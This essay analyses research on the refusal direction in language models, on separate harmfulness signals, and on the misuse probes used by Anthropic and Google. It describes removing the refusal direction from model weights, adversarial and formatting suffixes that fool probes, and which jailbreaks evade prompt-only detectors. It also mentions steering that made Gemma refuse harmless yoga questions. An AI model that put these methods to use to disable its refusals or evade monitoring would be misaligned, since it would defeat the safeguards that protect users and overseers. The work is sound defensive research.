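Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations at the markers that chat software inserts between the user's message and the reply, and subtracted one average from the other:

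r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

This produced one candidate direction for every layer and marker. The team kept the candidate that gave the most control over refusal while changing the model's other behaviour least. To remove it from an activation vector x, they used

x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and r̂·x measures how far x extends along it. In a toy model with two activations, let r̂ be (0.6, 0.8) and x be (5, 10). Then r̂·x is 11, and x′ is (5 − 6.6, 10 − 8.8) = (−1.6, 1.2), which has nothing left along r̂.

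Removing the direction at every layer and token largely stopped the models from refusing a set of 100 harmful requests. Adding r at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The team could also build the removal permanently into a model's weights, using less than $5 of computing for a model with 70 billion parameters.

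In a smaller experiment, the most relevant one for safeguards, Arditi and colleagues added an adversarial suffix to 128 harmful instructions for Qwen 1.8B. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually gibberish, that makes a model comply with a harmful request. It lowered the activations along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless instructions, while a random suffix of the same length left them high. The parts of the model that contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix.

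A detector that read only this direction would therefore have caught the requests that the model was going to refuse anyway and missed the jailbroken ones, which are the only ones a second safeguard is needed for. The experiment covered one model and one suffix, but any jailbreak that works by suppressing refusal also suppresses the signal that such a detector relies on.

### Harm without refusal

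Arditi and colleagues did not claim to know what their direction represented. They had computed it from harmful and harmless instructions, so it might have represented harm or danger. If it did, a jailbreak that suppressed it would have been a problem for harm detectors too.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped by harmfulness. Harmful requests that a model wrongly accepted lay near other harmful requests, and harmless ones that it wrongly refused lay near other harmless ones. At the last token before the reply, activations for the same requests grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

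The team computed a direction from each place. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1, which means they were about 84 degrees apart, close to a right angle. But adding either direction to a harmless request made the model refuse, so refusals alone could not show that the two meant different things. The team therefore asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Zhao and colleagues give two examples:

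| Request | Answer without intervention | After changing the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The difference between refusal and harm is clearest in the bomb request. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have left the answer at "Certainly". Instead, the model answered with the word that sounds like a refusal, even though in this test that word meant a bomb was harmless.

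A reader of the team's summary of the paper objected that answering "No" differs from declining to answer, so the result might undermine the idea that this direction governs refusal at all. The team conceded that the effect may be shallower than a true refusal. In the team's view, the direction makes the model produce words that mean refusal, and the context determines which ones.

Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high, so a detector that reads the harmfulness signal can catch attacks that one reading the refusal signal would miss. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard, which checks whether a request's activations are closer to those of harmful requests or harmless ones. On persuasion jailbreaks against Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, an external classifier from Meta. The harmfulness signal also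 barely changed when the team fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions.

These results establish the distinction better than they establish the detector, which later did worse than a word-frequency classifier on unfamiliar data.

### Attacks that hide the harm as well

Jailbreaks can also weaken the harmfulness signal. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) had already found that successful jailbreaks significantly lowered this signal at the end of the instruction in most of the models it covered. Poems and distracting extra tasks lowered it most but were not the most successful attacks, so jailbreaks must also work in ways other than hiding the harm.

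*HARC* (2026) tracks both signals across the prompt and the reply for three well-known attacks. DAN tells the model to play a character with no rules, PAIR has a second model rewrite the request until it works, and CodeAttack disguises the request as a programming task.

| Attack | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Intact | Suppressed | Strong |
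| PAIR | Negative | Active | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

A harm detector that read only the prompt would catch DAN and probably miss the other two. Reading the reply as well would give it another chance to catch all three. By the time the model is replying, the refusal signal has also returned under DAN and PAIR, but *HARC* reports that it returns too late to change what the model does. A separate safeguard can still use that signal to stop the answer.

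*HARC* supports Anthropic's choice to keep scoring while the model writes. It also suggests one reason why Google's selected probe, which reads only the prompt, missed so many attacks rewritten as stories. Google modelled its first version of those attacks on PAIR. *HARC* could not have influenced either company's design, because it appeared in July 2026, six months after both had described their probes.

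Refusal has also turned out to be more complex than the 2024 paper's title implies. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) contrasts the 2024 result with later work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found several independent directions that control refusal, and whole cones of such directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computes a separate direction for each category of prompts that a model should not comply with, and compares the features behind these directions.

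In models that reason before they answer, refusal also depends on the chain of thought. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) describes tests on 100 harmful instructions that such models had refused. Changing the activations was less effective at making a model comply when it had to keep its original chain of thought than when it could write a new one. A compliant chain of thought also influenced the answer on its own, after the researchers had stopped changing the activations. A developer who wanted to detect refusal in a current model would therefore need more than the single direction from 2024.

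### What the two papers cite

Probing predates this work. Alain and Bengio intended their 2016 probes as a diagnostic tool. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues brought the approach closer to safety by comparing activations on harmful and harmless inputs to find how a model represents harm. According to Arditi and colleagues, Zou's team held that this representation was distinct from refusal and found that adversarial suffixes did not significantly alter it.

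A year before the refusal direction and two years before Latent Guard, then, there was already evidence that a model can keep a readable harm signal while a jailbreak works. Both companies cite that paper. Their complete reference lists divide as follows:

| Work | In Anthropic's list | In Google's list |
|---|---|---|
| Alain and Bengio, on linear probes | Yes | Yes |
| Zou, Phan and colleagues, on representation engineering | Yes | Yes |
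| McKenzie and colleagues, on high-stakes conversations | Yes | Yes |
| Arditi and colleagues, on the refusal direction | No | No |
| Zhao and colleagues, on harmfulness and refusal | No | No |

Kramár and colleagues trace a line of research from Alain and Bengio through Zou's team to McKenzie's team and to work on detecting deception. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues cite much of the same work when they introduce their linear probes.

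Google's selected probe design draws on interpretability research that was not about refusal. It builds on the first attention probe, which Kramár and colleagues credit to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a paper that set out to test a different interpretability tool. Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda worked on both that paper and Google's.

### The case that the debt is small

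The designs, like the citations, suggest that the probes owe little to research on refusal. Some academic researchers have built safeguards on the refusal direction by measuring how far each prompt's activations extend along it and giving that number to a classifier. Anthropic and Google instead collected text labelled harmful or harmless and let training find whatever weights predicted the labels.

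Arditi and colleagues looked for one direction, in one layer and at one token position, that changed the model's behaviour when they added or removed it. Anthropic's probe instead uses every token and did best with activations from all layers at once. Google's probe passes the activations of one layer through a small neural network and then through ten attention heads. Neither Anthropic nor Google reports testing whether its probe's weights correspond to anything that causes the model to refuse.

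A classifier doesn't need such a test because it can use any signal that accompanies harm, even one that has no effect on the model's reply. A researcher who wants to explain refusal has to rule out signals that have no effect, which is why so much of the 2024 paper is about interventions.

The remaining resemblance is that misuse probes and refusal research both contrast harmful prompts with harmless ones. They look related partly because both took this method from earlier work. Arditi and colleagues say they used an established technique for their refusal research, and they cite *Representation Engineering* among its sources.

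### The case for a real debt

The best evidence on the other side is a March 2025 progress update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2, an open Google model. They call the task similar to refusal, but they ignored whether the model refused, so a prompt kept its harmful label even when a jailbreak succeeded.

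So the team had defined its target by contrasting it with refusal four months before Zhao and colleagues published their paper. Four of the update's eight authors (Nanda, Arthur Conmy, János Kramár and Rohin Shah) also co-wrote the Google probe paper, which has seven authors. They very probably knew about the refusal direction, since Nanda had been the primary supervisor of the project that found it.

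The other overlaps are looser. Conmy proposed the Google probe project, but the refusal paper only thanks him for general support. Nina Panickssery, who first proposed looking for a linear refusal direction, worked at Anthropic when the refusal paper came out, but she is not an author of Anthropic's probe paper. Hoagy Cunningham, who led the methodology of Anthropic's probes, came from another branch of interpretability, as first author of an early paper on sparse autoencoders.

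Refusal research may also have made probes look more worthwhile. It showed that a simple linear operation on activations could control an important behaviour in 13 models, which makes it more plausible that a weighted sum of activations could detect something important too. It also showed how easily refusal training can fail, which gave developers a reason to want a safeguard that does not rely on it. But developers had plenty of other evidence for both points. Jailbreaks had made the weakness of refusal training obvious, and Anthropic was training linear classifiers on bioweapons prompts by 2024.

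The missing citations are good evidence that the probes did not take their method from research on refusal, but poor evidence that this research had no general influence. Researchers seldom leave out work whose method they used, and Nanda would have had every reason to mention his own paper if the Google probes had been built on it. Researchers often leave out background that shaped their thinking, though, particularly when it has become common knowledge in their field. Because some authors worked on both, an idea could have passed from one to the other, but establishing that it changed a decision would require the teams' planning documents or recollections.

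### Sparse autoencoders did the same job less well

For several years, many interpretability researchers hoped that a more ambitious tool, the sparse autoencoder, would produce better safeguards. This small network learns a large dictionary of directions in activation space, called features, and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of dangerous pathogens. A classifier that uses features is easier to inspect than one that uses raw activations, and researchers hoped it would also generalise better because it could rely on a few relevant concepts.

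In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) compared classifiers built on dictionary features with classifiers built on raw activations, using harmful and harmless prompts about biological weapons. The two did about equally well on most of the synthetic data. Features did better on prompts translated into other languages or written in codes such as base64, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.90, while raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people. The team called raw activations a strong baseline and noted that features added a lot of complexity.

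Features were more useful for finding out what a classifier had learned. One feature that counted towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, which happened to be common in the harmless training examples. Bricken and colleagues wrote three suffixes in that style, with requests such as 2,000 words with references, and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Both kinds of classifier rated almost all of the 900 resulting prompts harmless.

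This counts against Anthropic's later claim that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its output. The suffixes were ordinary English, and they fooled both a plain probe and the one built on features. However, the researchers needed access to the model's features to find them, which an outside attacker would lack, and better training data could remove that particular weakness. Two of the researchers, Ethan Perez and Mrinank Sharma, later supervised the 2026 probe project, so Anthropic's team knew that a probe could fail in this way.

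Smith and colleagues ran a harder test at Google DeepMind. They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, some with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They also included prompts that looked harmful but had a harmless purpose, such as a request to put a dangerous question into capital letters. Plain linear probes were nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe restricted to one autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

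A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, with no limit on the number of features, also did worse than the plain probe on unfamiliar prompts, apparently because the autoencoder had lost some of the information the plain probe used. As in Anthropic's study, though, the features helped the team find accidental differences between its harmful and harmless data.

Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion across many classification tasks. Autoencoders sometimes won on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. The ordinary methods could also find accidental patterns in the data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough method for comparison.

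*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers a possible explanation. On artificial data where the researchers knew the true features, three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of them, even though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. If the same is true of language models, a sparse autoencoder can reproduce activations fairly well and still lack the concept a safeguard needs.

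### Do probes count as a success for interpretability?

Because of their negative result, Smith and colleagues gave less priority to basic work on autoencoders. They wrote that linear probes could already monitor frontier models in many ways with little compute. Ten months later, several of them reported that probes were running in Gemini. But the probes' earlier near-perfect scores had been too encouraging. In the later tests, a linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts.

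Anthropic claims the credit more directly in its January 2026 announcement, which describes probes as "a technique that builds on our interpretability research" but does not name the research.

In the accompanying paper, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues cite the 2024 autoencoder study only as an alternative approach. The announcement also describes a signal of harm that appears before Claude has settled on a response. That resembles what Zhao and colleagues found, but neither the announcement nor the paper reports measuring the signal.

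In a 2025 discussion of the Google DeepMind update, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued for a stricter standard, under which a probe counts as an ordinary baseline from outside interpretability if researchers use it only to classify and never use the direction it finds. When such a baseline wins, he added, people should conclude that interpretability as a whole is less necessary than they had believed. He also doubted that people could learn much about autoencoders from the experiment, because even a perfect set of features might not make a classifier generalise better.

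Nanda replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that such a large gap suggested the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts. He stressed that the probing result was only one of several reasons his team changed direction.

The published probes are not a success for interpretability by Marks's standard, because both companies use only the score. That seems right about the method, which needs labelled data and access to activations but no explanation of the model. It is less fair to interpretability researchers, who kept comparing their more elaborate tools with plain probes, published the results when the plain probes performed better, and then helped to put probes into products.

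### A probe could rely on refusal by accident

A probe might also rely on refusal without its designers intending it. Models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests, so in a training set of such prompts, the harmful label almost always coincides with a coming refusal, and the probe can learn to detect either one. Only examples where harm and refusal don't coincide, such as successful jailbreaks and harmless requests that the model refuses, push the probe towards detecting harm itself.

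Google's results do not rule this out. Its selected probe missed few known jailbreaks, but those jailbreaks did not have to work on Gemini to be included in the test. All the story attacks it missed drew harmful answers, as one would expect if the probe relied partly on refusal. But unfamiliar wording could explain the misses equally well, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had only the text as input, also missed some of these attacks.

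Anthropic's probe has some protection because its training data includes exchanges in which the reply itself is harmful. That protection may be incomplete, since *HARC* found that the refusal signal can return while a model is complying.

Either company could check by finding the refusal direction in its own model, removing it from the activations and scoring the same prompts again. For a linear probe with weights w that reads one layer, the new total before the bias is

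w·x′ = w·x − (r̂·x)(w·r̂)

If the weights are at right angles to the refusal direction, w·r̂ is zero and no score changes. If w·r̂ is large, the scores of harmful prompts could fall sharply, and the drop in recall would show how much the probe had relied on refusal. A probe that reads every layer needs a separate correction for each one. We could not tell from the result which research the designers had read, but a large drop would mean that the probe tends to fail on the same attacks as the model's own refusals.
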